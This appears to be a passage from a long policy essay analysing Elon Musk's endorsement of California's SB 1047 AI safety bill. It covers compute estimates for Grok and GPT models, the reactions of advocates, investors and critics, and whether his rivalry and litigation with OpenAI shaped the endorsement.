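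| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Grok-4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

Grok-3 clearly exceeded the bill's computing threshold. Musk said that it took ten times as much computing as Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2, that would be 3 × 10^26 operations, which is three times the threshold, though lower than Epoch's direct estimate for Grok-3.

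The model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million. At that rate, $1 million for every 10^24 operations, Grok-3 would have cost about $460 million to train. These numbers are rough because they rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

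A cruder calculation gives a lower cost, but one still above the threshold. xAI trained Grok-3 on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at best in the number format commonly used for training, so the cluster would have needed at least 53 days to do 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 53 days cost about $255 million. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024, so it could easily have afforded a run of this size when Musk posted.

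### When the duties would have started

If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. In the first days of that month, Musk announced that Grok-3 had finished pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The bill's first group of duties applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model, so xAI could have argued that they did not apply to Grok-3, because its training began before the law was in force.

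xAI could not have made that argument about the release of Grok-3, which it launched in mid-February 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks*, 2025). Before the launch, it would have had to complete and document the bill's pre-release assessment and put safeguards in place.

Within 30 days of the launch, so by about 19 March, xAI would have owed the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The statement would have had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, estimate the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying. xAI could hardly have written this without a protocol, so in practice it would have needed one for Grok-3 even if it had won the argument about timing.

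xAI would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its first independent audit would have come in 2026, and fines would have covered only harm or threats occurring from 1 January of that year. At a training cost of $460 million, the maximum fine would have been $46 million for a first violation and $138 million for a later one.

The whistleblower rules would have applied to more than Grok-3. Once xAI had trained one covered model, they would also have protected an engineer worried about Grok-2 and, very probably, Hendrycks, an adviser paid a dollar a year.

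Grok-4 was probably the first xAI model to which the full list of requirements would have applied, including the requirement that, before training started, xAI have a written protocol and a way to shut the model down. This depends on how much of the training took place in 2025, which xAI has not made clear.

### The comparison with OpenAI

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations. On this evidence, the first model covered by the bill Musk endorsed would have been xAI's.

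OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok-3 came out. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would have put it outside the bill. That estimate is weak because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own checks. If the true figure was 1.6 times higher, GPT-4.5 would have exceeded the bill's compute threshold.

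Evidence about the hardware suggests that GPT-4.5 was a covered model. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the smallest cluster over the shortest period could have done 3.1 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. Large training runs typically achieve about a third of peak, which would bring the total to roughly 10^26, so a larger cluster or a longer run would make GPT-4.5 a covered model. Its cost would not have excluded it, because Epoch AI's figures run from about $200 million to a little under Grok-4's $500 million.

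Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, because from about September 2024 developers had learned to get much more out of the later stages of training. They could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and reach the same performance. If GPT-5 fell below 10^26 operations, the law would have covered Grok-3 and Grok-4 but not OpenAI's flagship, at least until the state could change the threshold in 2027. Neither Musk nor Wiener could have known this in August 2024, but Musk did know that he was building one of the largest computing clusters in the world and that his next model would use it.

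### Beside the other heads of frontier developers

No other head of a frontier developer wrote that California should pass the bill. Jason Kwon, rather than Sam Altman, signed OpenAI's letter. Dario Amodei came closest, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that the company's letter was not an endorsement.

Amodei's letter was nevertheless much more useful to anyone deciding on the bill. He went through the bill's benefits and remaining faults, and a reader could check his reasoning against the text. Musk's post gave legislators nothing to check, and was valuable because he owned a company that had said it expected to come under the bill.

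## How safety advocates, investors and critics reacted

Musk gave few reasons for supporting SB 1047, so most people who responded argued about his motives. The bill's supporters generally took him at his word, while its opponents generally looked for an ulterior motive.

### Safety advocates

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who had defended the bill all summer, thought Musk was sincere because he began the post by admitting that the decision was hard and would upset people. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Musk knew he would lose friends over the endorsement and went ahead anyway. Mowshowitz's rule of thumb was that people who say they are conflicted usually mean it, whichever side they end up on. He also noted that Musk was normally much less nuanced about politics.

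The rule is sensible but proves little here, because Musk could also have presented his support as a painful duty to disguise a plan to hurt his competitors. Supporting the bill did carry social consequences in Silicon Valley, which helps Mowshowitz's case. Aidan McLau, an AI founder and self-described accelerationist who announced his own support at about the same time, called it "coming out of the closet" and wrote that there was a general stigma against founders who backed regulation.

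Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought Musk seemed to have read the bill, though nothing Musk wrote that day shows that he had. Critch urged people who opposed the bill based on old drafts to look again, which was fair advice to anyone still complaining about provisions that the August amendments had removed. He also warned that if the bill failed, a backlash might lead to cruder laws.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more excited by Musk's endorsement than by any other, and guessed that Dan Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for it. Opponents in Silicon Valley had portrayed the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" trying to crush progress. That description did not fit Musk, who built rockets and electric cars and had endorsed Donald Trump six weeks earlier. His support was a good answer to that portrayal of the bill's backers, though it did not help anyone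 decide whether the bill would work.

Other supporters of the bill were less enthusiastic about Musk. *In Support of SB 1047*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote after a two-year leave at OpenAI, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as supporters and then adds Musk, "for whatever that's worth". Mowshowitz thought Musk was "grasping at straws" in hoping that a truth-seeking AI would choose to keep people around.

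One of Mowshowitz's readers thought Musk had acquired one good idea about AI risk more than ten years earlier and was not lying when he repeated it, but had never reconciled it with his other opinions. Musk was backing a presidential candidate who, the reader thought, would leave the federal government less able to do anything new or complicated, and whose running mate was an accelerationist. This is probably the most useful of the friendly interpretations, because it explains how Musk could mean what he said about the bill and still do things that made AI regulation less likely.

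Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast after the veto that support for SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. Musk endorsed the bill, but remarks like Aaronson's suggest that the community still did not regard him as one of its own.

### Investors and accelerationists

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in xAI, joked that Musk's plan was to move out of California and then support a law that would hurt the state. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the e/acc movement and is known online as "Beff Jezos", made the same point.

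The joke referred to Musk's July announcement that he would move SpaceX from Hawthorne to Starbase, Texas, and X from San Francisco to Austin, as KQED reported. His "final straw" was a new state law that barred school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child changed gender identification. Wiener replied that Musk had benefited from the state's taxpayer subsidies.

But xAI, the only one of the three companies that would have had to comply with SB 1047, had not joined the move. Musk answered the charge by writing that xAI's team was mainly in Palo Alto, and Mowshowitz made the same point. Even if Casado's firm was right that a developer could escape the bill by leaving California, the bill would still have hurt developers that stayed, including xAI, whose engineers were still there.

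Some opponents of the bill agreed with Wiener that companies could not avoid it by leaving California. A commenter on policy researcher Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, complained that California had written the bill to apply nationally and that to get away from it "you'd need to leave America". The final text did not settle whether leaving the state would be enough.

Casado may have meant only that Musk no longer had much reason to care about California's economy. That would be fair regarding SpaceX and X, but it does not explain why Musk would accept new duties for xAI.

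Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI, asked why Musk would support a bill that she argued would "materially hurt xAI" by damaging open-source AI. She was "pretty sure" that Grok-2 could not have caught up with the best models without open-source models and techniques. Mowshowitz answered that people sometimes support laws for reasons other than narrow self-interest, and that Musk had been talking about existential risk for years.

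Reddy and Casado could not both be right about Musk's interests. If the bill hurt xAI, his support went against his own interests, which is some evidence that he meant it. If he stood to gain from the bill, Casado and the other sceptics needed to explain how, and a joke about moving house did not explain that.

Reddy gave no evidence for her claim about Grok-2, and the bill would not have applied to any open model that existed in August 2024. Her worry makes more sense for later models. Startup investors shared it, including Einar Vollset of the venture fund TinySeed, who said the bill could stop open-source models, according to CryptoPolitan's *Elon Musk endorses California AI bill but tech bosses are divided* (2024).

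In the comments under Aaronson's post, Nick Moran made a more careful version of the argument. He pointed out that a developer had to guard against harm from modified copies of its model. These included copies that strangers had fine-tuned for up to $10 million, and copies they had changed in other ways or combined with other software, with no limit on spending. He could not see how anyone could do this without keeping the weights private.

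Aaronson replied with the example of a company that discovers its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights, and then somebody removes the refusals with a day's computing. Aaronson thought the company would share the blame because it knew how easily people could undo its precautions. He wrote that the law was meant to discourage companies from publishing the weights in such cases.

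The bill did not ban open models, and it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety. But it would have given a company good reason not to publish a model it knew would be dangerous if its safeguards were removed. Musk, who had published the weights of the first Grok in March 2024, did not mention this effect on open models.

Reddy also told Musk that it was too early to pass a bill when nobody understood exactly how AI could be dangerous. Musk had answered that objection in 2017, when he told the governors not to wait for a disaster. Much of SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to find out what their models could do, which is reasonable if nobody knows.

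Ari Paul, who ran the investment firm BlockTower Capital, suspected that Musk had built his data centre before worrying about regulation and was now looking for a competitive edge, CryptoPolitan reported. His suspicion has slight merit, because Grok-3 would probably have escaped the duties that applied before training, but so would any model that OpenAI, Google or Meta started training in 2024. The bill also regulated the training and release of models, so xAI would have gained nothing under it from finishing its data centre early.

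Some of the bill's most prominent opponents, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, do not appear to have replied to Musk's post. Hetzner's report on the endorsement includes a post in which Yann LeCun called the bill "ignominious", but LeCun wrote it on 12 July, before the endorsement, in praise of an article by Andrew Ng.

### The calls to boycott Anthropic

After Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August, an opponent of the bill called for a boycott of the company in a post that drew more than 600,000 views. The opponent accused Anthropic of being behind the legislation, although the company had told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that its customers were "actively paying attention to how decelerationist your policy people make you".

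Brian Chau, a writer who had opposed SB 1047 from the start, discussed the campaign in From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?* He wrote that he instinctively disliked the viral post because it reminded him of political movements in which people win points by persecuting others and end up punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. But he agreed entirely with Tan, and thought that a company should face commercial consequences for the policies it supports.

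Chau thought the useful and deserving targets were Anthropic as a company, Wiener, Hendrycks, and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. He would have left alone anonymous accounts, people with no power who posted on social media, and people trying to stay out of politics. He was very reluctant to go after individual Anthropic employees, who disagreed with one another and often had good reason to get on with their work.

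Musk said more in favour of the bill than Anthropic had, yet there is no sign that anyone organised a boycott of xAI, X or Tesla over it. xAI would have been a fair target by Chau's criteria. But Chau was writing about Anthropic's letter, probably before Musk had posted, so Musk's absence from his list does not show that Chau was being lenient.

The most likely reason for the difference is commercial. Anthropic sold access to its models to software companies that could easily switch suppliers, many of them startups funded by Y Combinator or Andreessen Horowitz. xAI offered Grok mainly to paying subscribers of X. Musk was also a hero to many accelerationists, and he owned the network where they did most of their arguing. Anthropic was already known as the cautious company with links to effective altruism, so its letter confirmed what its critics believed about it, while Musk's post confused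 them.

Musk was right that his position would annoy people, but the reaction was mostly sarcasm, which bears on Mowshowitz's argument about sincerity. Anthropic took a greater risk, although it said less than Musk did.

### Charges of hypocrisy

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, mocked Musk's "chutzpah" in calling himself a long-time advocate of AI safety after, as Thierer saw it, spending ten years evading federal car-safety officials over self-driving software. He added that Musk kept calling AI an existential threat while hiring many engineers to build it.

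"Evading" is too strong, given Tesla's recall of its driver-assistance software in 2023. The second charge is harder to answer, and even Mowshowitz thought it a very good point. Axios noted that Musk had called for a pause on AI while his own AI projects went ahead, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals". Musk's defence was that others would build AI whether or not he did, which may excuse him for starting a company but not for having weaker safeguards.

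None of this was an argument against the bill, because if Musk's company was less careful than its competitors, that was a reason to want a law that applied to it.

Thierer mainly feared that Musk was making it easier for Trump's supporters to favour "extreme AI regulation", which he thought would be "horrible over the long haul" whatever happened in California. Two months earlier, Semafor had written hopefully about the same possibility. It noted that Trump had once called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", and suggested that Musk, who was growing close to him again, might persuade him to push for federal regulation.

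Both predictions depended on Musk using his influence with Republicans to promote AI safety. Casado does not seem to have worried much that he would. In December 2024, after Trump's election, Fortune (2024) noted that Musk, Trump's new ally, had supported SB 1047, but reported that Casado was "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy.

Critics on the left distrusted Musk and already suspected that talk of AI catastrophe served the industry. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had told the magazine *Jacobin* that she saw stories about existential risk as a way "to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful regulation. Musk's endorsement gave people who shared this view no reason to trust the bill, because he had an AI company himself. When a news report mentioned that Hendrycks also advised xAI, one commenter on a discussion forum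 wrote, "Elon Musk, paragon of consumer protection. Let's just trust his safety guy."

The bill won over some people on the left that autumn. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten quoted sympathetic articles from the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, and thought the fight had shown socialists that people worried about AI were willing to oppose big technology companies. *Jacobin* summed up the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. Musk does not fit easily on either side, and his endorsement probably did little to help the bill with this audience.

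### Musk and Wiener against Pelosi and e/acc

The *Mercury News*, in a story that Currier (2024) excerpted on his blog, called the Trump-supporting Musk an "unlikely ally" of Wiener, a progressive Democrat. Politico's California politics reporter, Jeremy White, observed that the two men had often clashed. San Francisco's Democratic mayor, London Breed, came out against the bill the day Musk posted. She agreed with its aims but wanted more consultation and no "unnecessary bureaucracy", according to *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* story reprinted by Government Technology.

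Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, said he was not surprised by Musk's position but that AI policy was still "weird". He wrote that Pelosi and e/acc were on one side and Musk and Wiener on the other, and he liked this. Sam D'Amico, the head of a hardware startup, was also glad that the issue had no clear partisan slant, "yet". Mowshowitz thought that both camps should want to keep it that way, presumably because a cause that belongs to one party stalls whenever the other is in power.

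Each side presented itself as nonpartisan. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), sent to the governor the day after Musk's post, described its signatories as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". They accepted that the amendments had been made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models. After the Assembly vote on 28 August, Wiener said he was proud of the "diverse coalition" behind the bill, according to AFP's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill* (2024).

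Wiener seems never to have answered Musk's post directly. His statement that evening replied to Breed, whom he praised at length before disagreeing with her. He had argued with Musk over the schools law six weeks earlier, and as a San Francisco Democrat he had little to gain from thanking one of Trump's best-known supporters.

Local politics may explain part of the split among Democrats. Politico had reported that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. KQED quoted her denial that same week: "They don't know what they're talking about." Several other Democrats in Congress who had no such family interest also considered the bill ill-informed, which was her stated reason for opposing it.

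Voters do not seem to have divided by party either. Alexander described a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, after an earlier one had used loaded questions. Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The bill already had this support when Musk added a famous Republican-leaning name to a debate that had mostly taken place among Democrats and technology investors.

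His support did less to weaken the charge that SB 1047 was a project of effective altruists. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* had made that charge in August, stressing that the "Effective Altruism-based" Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. Musk was not a member of the movement, but a determined critic could still connect him to it because he had praised William MacAskill's book, given millions to the Future of Life Institute and taken Hendrycks on as his safety adviser.

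Casado, Paul and Thierer accused Musk of scheming or hypocrisy. Like most people who replied to him, they did not try to portray him as doing the bidding of a charity movement, which suggests that they did not expect anyone to believe it.

Better evidence against the charge came from supporters unconnected with the movement. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and Alexander joked that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Alexander thought this was largely because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs. Ball complained that some of the actors who signed a letter for the bill dismissed the danger of catastrophe. After the veto, he worried that safety advocates would give up on people like him and join the unions in a general campaign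 against AI.

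## Was the endorsement aimed at OpenAI?

Musk was suing OpenAI when he endorsed SB 1047. He had filed the case three weeks earlier, on 5 August 2024, and OpenAI had come out against the bill five days before his endorsement. The lawsuit and OpenAI's opposition are better reasons to suspect a move against a competitor than any that Casado or Paul offered.

### From co-founder to plaintiff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders feared that one person or one profit-seeking company might end up controlling advanced AI, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At its launch, OpenAI announced up to $1 billion in promised donations. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk eventually conceded in testimony that he had given $38 million over several years.

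By 2017 the founders had decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete with Google. They discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority and choose four of the twelve directors, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would choose one each. Musk later told jurors that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. His co-founders had second thoughts, the plan collapsed, and he left the board in 2018. According to Altman, in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk wanted either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his children to inherit that control.

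OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 without him, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. Musk started xAI in 2023. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, dropped the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) describes a complaint centered on his donations, which he said OpenAI had accepted on understandings it later broke.

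### The case up to the verdict

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, but offered to speed up the trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). She thought it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its original purpose. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

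OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April accusing Musk of a long campaign of harassment, in court and in public, meant to help xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025) reported that the judge refused in August to dismiss the accusation, which meant only that OpenAI could try to prove it. Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge made OpenAI wait to investigate Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company.

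The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the conversion, which OpenAI had completed the previous October. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed the case.

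The jurors answered only questions about timing, so they never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. There is no sign yet of a ruling.

His companies have also fought OpenAI in other courts. On 15 June 2026 another federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets through a former engineer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A third dispute, in Texas, concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple in September but kept its antitrust claims against OpenAI, according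 to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

All this makes rivalry a plausible motive for almost anything Musk does that involves OpenAI. But most of it happened after he endorsed the bill in August 2024, and the fact that he sued OpenAI that month doesn't rule out that he honestly supported the bill.

### What the trial showed about his motives

SB 1047 does not seem to have come up at the trial. The judge told both sides not to argue about the dangers of AI to humanity and said she would not let it sidetrack the case, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's sincerity about safety came up anyway, because his lawyers presented him as the defender of OpenAI's original mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in his opening statement that they were in court because Musk "now competes with OpenAI", KION reported.

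Under questioning by his own lawyer, Musk argued that only people who were not trying to make money from AI could be trusted to keep it from killing everyone. Savitt then asked whether running an AI company for profit created a safety risk. Musk said it created some, and agreed that xAI had the same problem. This admission hurts his credibility as a safety advocate, but it fits with supporting SB 1047, since someone who thinks profit makes AI companies careless has good reason to want a law that covers all of them, including his own.

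Savitt's theory was that Musk's worries grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The history gives this some support. In 2013, Musk worried about Larry Page controlling AI, and after failing to get control of OpenAI, he worried about Altman controlling it. But SB 1047 would have given new powers over every large developer, including xAI, to California's attorney general, not to Musk.

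Savitt also attacked the record that Musk's defenders rely on. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The account of that meeting in Isaacson's biography also came from Musk, so it is fair to give it less weight. Musk's remarks at MIT in 2014 and to the governors in 2017 don't have this weakness, because he made them in front of audiences.

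Savitt asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Musk answered, "Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes such documents too. He may have been joking, but the answer did him little good, because someone who had endorsed a bill built around written safety protocols might be expected to know what was in OpenAI's. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) listed his failure to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial among his setbacks. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had once called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk about safety.

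The jury ruled only on dates, but its verdict is also evidence about Musk's motive for suing. If he knew about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, as the jury found, then discovering it was not what led him to sue in 2024. OpenAI said he sued because of xAI. His lawyers pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, after which, they argued, OpenAI gave up on safety and openness. The jury's finding fits OpenAI's explanation better, but it is weaker evidence of why he endorsed SB 1047, because the bill would have applied to OpenAI's competitors as well.

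### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company supports a rule because the rule burdens competitors more than itself. The company may accept some costs of its own if it wins enough of the business its competitors lose. Suppose SB 1047 had caused xAI's competitors to lose business worth *L* dollars a year, a share *s* of that business had moved to xAI, and xAI had spent *c* dollars a year on compliance. Even if every dollar of new business were pure profit, Musk would have gained from the bill only if *s* × *L* exceeded *c*.

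The endorsement probably wasn't aimed at OpenAI. In August 2024 xAI offered Grok mainly to subscribers of X, so most customers who left OpenAI would have gone to Google or Anthropic. If competitors had lost $200 million of business, which is a generous guess, and 5 percent of it had gone to xAI, xAI would have gained $10 million in sales. It would have come out ahead only if its own auditors, compliance staff and paperwork cost less than that.

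OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also done part of the work already by publishing frameworks for testing their models for dangerous abilities, while xAI had not published one. An audit costs roughly the same for a chatbot with ten million users as for one with two hundred million, so a company with fewer users pays more per user. Considering only fixed costs, the bill would have been harder on xAI than on OpenAI.

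These sums were small for everybody, though. xAI had just raised $6 billion, and $10 million is less than 0.2 percent of that. A bill expensive enough to cripple OpenAI would presumably have crippled xAI too, and if the bill was cheap to obey, it is unclear how Musk could have used it to hurt OpenAI.

A more promising explanation is that the bill would have delayed the leading company. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The leading company is likely to build such a model first, and the others can catch up while it waits. The pause that Musk called for in 2023 would have helped xAI in the same way. But the company in second place would face the same rule when it reached the same abilities some months later, so it would gain time only once. xAI also planned to catch up by building bigger models faster than anyone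 else, which would have brought it under the bill very early.

The bill's whistleblower rules might also have hurt OpenAI more than xAI. They would have protected staff who took safety concerns to the state, and former OpenAI employees had complained publicly that summer about exit agreements that stopped them from criticising the company. xAI was younger and had fewer people who might complain. Nothing Musk wrote suggests that he was thinking about this difference.

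The bill was a weak way to damage OpenAI compared with Musk's lawsuit. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, the maximum fine for a first violation involving GPT-4.5 would have been about $20 million to $50 million. The lawsuit sought up to $134 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Time (2026) that a ruling for Musk would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI. The bill would also have put duties on Musk's own company, xAI, which the lawsuit did not.

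### A cheap way to embarrass OpenAI

Musk could endorse the bill with a post on X, without hiring lobbyists, so he did not need to expect much from it. In 2023, Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI, but his company was now fighting a bill that did so. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had pointed out the contradiction in an open letter a few days before Musk's post. Musk was about to argue in court that OpenAI had abandoned its safety mission, and by supporting the bill he could set himself apart from the company on safety.

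This explanation, unlike raising rivals' costs, accounts for why Musk seems to have done nothing beyond posting. A company that wants a law to burden its competitors needs the law to pass, and would normally lobby for it. If Musk only wanted to look better than Altman, the posts were enough.

None of Musk's reported posts about the bill on the day he endorsed it mentions OpenAI, though he often attacks the company. The Next Web reported that he contacted Brockman about a settlement two days before jury selection in 2026. When Brockman proposed that he drop the claims against him and Altman, Musk threatened to make them "the most hated men in America". The endorsement's wording also makes it a poor attack, because Musk called the decision tough, while someone trying to shame OpenAI for opposing the bill would have called it easy.

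The date of Musk's endorsement is less suspicious than it looks, because the Assembly was about to vote and many others were taking sides too. Someone with no interest in OpenAI who had put off the decision would also have posted then.

### Conviction, and what it cost

If Musk meant what he wrote, his support should match his earlier statements, and he should have been willing to accept some disadvantage for it. It matches his speeches since 2017 and, even more closely, the pause letter he signed in 2023.

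It is harder to judge how much Musk stood to lose by endorsing the bill. He acknowledged that it would affect xAI, and he was contradicting one of his own investors. xAI's announcement of its $6 billion funding round in May 2024 lists Andreessen Horowitz as a participant, and that firm had spent the summer fighting the bill. If Musk had cared only about keeping his investors happy, he would have stayed quiet.

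Musk's endorsement does not appear to have cost him Andreessen Horowitz's money. The firm, which opposed the bill, invested again when xAI raised another $6 billion in December 2024. Musk controlled xAI and could usually find other investors, so he could risk annoying one of them. The firm's opposition still counts against the theory that he was raising rivals' costs. As a shareholder in xAI, it would have shared in any advantage the bill gave Grok over ChatGPT. Either it did not expect such an advantage, or it thought the bill would cost its other companies more than xAI would gain.

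Musk's failure to lobby for the bill counts as much against sincere conviction as against a plan to burden competitors. Someone as frightened of AI as he said he was, and able to phone any legislator, might have done more than write a few posts. The facts fit mild conviction, the kind that leads a busy person to give an opinion when the subject comes up, better than the urgency he expressed in his speeches.

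### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks advised xAI and his organisation sponsored the bill, so he is the person most likely to have raised it with Musk. Scott Alexander's guess that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement is reasonable, but neither Musk nor Hendrycks has said publicly that Hendrycks asked for it.

The wording suggests that if Hendrycks did ask, Musk answered in his own words. Musk repeated his old comparison with other dangerous products instead of the sponsors' usual argument about turning the companies' own promises into law. He could also have been influenced by Hendrycks and still have believed in the bill, since he chose an adviser who shared his fears, and the adviser's organisation then produced a bill that addressed them.

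Critics made a harsher charge against Hendrycks himself, that he could profit from the bill. In July 2024 he had publicly launched Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI models. SB 1047 would have made large developers hire auditors every year, and critics argued that Gray Swan might get some of that work. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

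The charge against Hendrycks was fair while he held shares in Gray Swan, because a campaigner for compulsory audits should not own a company that might sell them. It has little bearing on Musk, who had no known stake in Gray Swan. It also doesn't support the idea that Hendrycks was working for xAI. He owned none of xAI, and the bill his group sponsored would probably have covered a Grok model before any of OpenAI's.

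### Reputation

Musk devoted half of the endorsement to his own history as an advocate of regulation, and in a later post that day he stressed that he was being consistent. He had reason to care how this looked. He had already appeared inconsistent by starting xAI so soon after signing the pause letter, and in August 2024 his lawyers were telling a court that he had funded OpenAI for the good of humanity. It would also have been embarrassing to stay silent about the country's best-known AI safety bill when his own safety adviser had sponsored it.

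Musk's wish to stay consistent with his earlier statements explains why he exaggerated with "20 years," gave no detail about the bill, and stopped at a few posts. He may also have been sincere, because people who have said something for ten years often both believe it and dislike being caught contradicting it. The phrase "bitter pill" suggests he felt bound by what he had said before.

If Musk hoped the record would help him in court, it did not help much. Savitt mocked him there as "the paladin of safety and regulation".

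### OpenAI's subpoenas

From August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised the company's restructuring. They were looking for evidence that Musk was behind the criticism. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven such groups. Some had also worked on AI bills, including Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, and the Future of Life Institute, which had supported the bill.

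The demands went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked some of these groups about every donor they had ever had, and requested their documents about OpenAI's restructuring. It asked Encode for everything on SB 53, the narrower law that followed SB 1047, and reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its communications about SB 1047. If Musk had secretly organised support for SB 1047, that last request might have turned up evidence of it.

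Field's report mentions no such link. Nathan Calvin had campaigned for SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and was now Encode's general counsel. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. In a post reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin explained that Encode had answered that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk did not exist. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, said that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, and that if Musk were the donor "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

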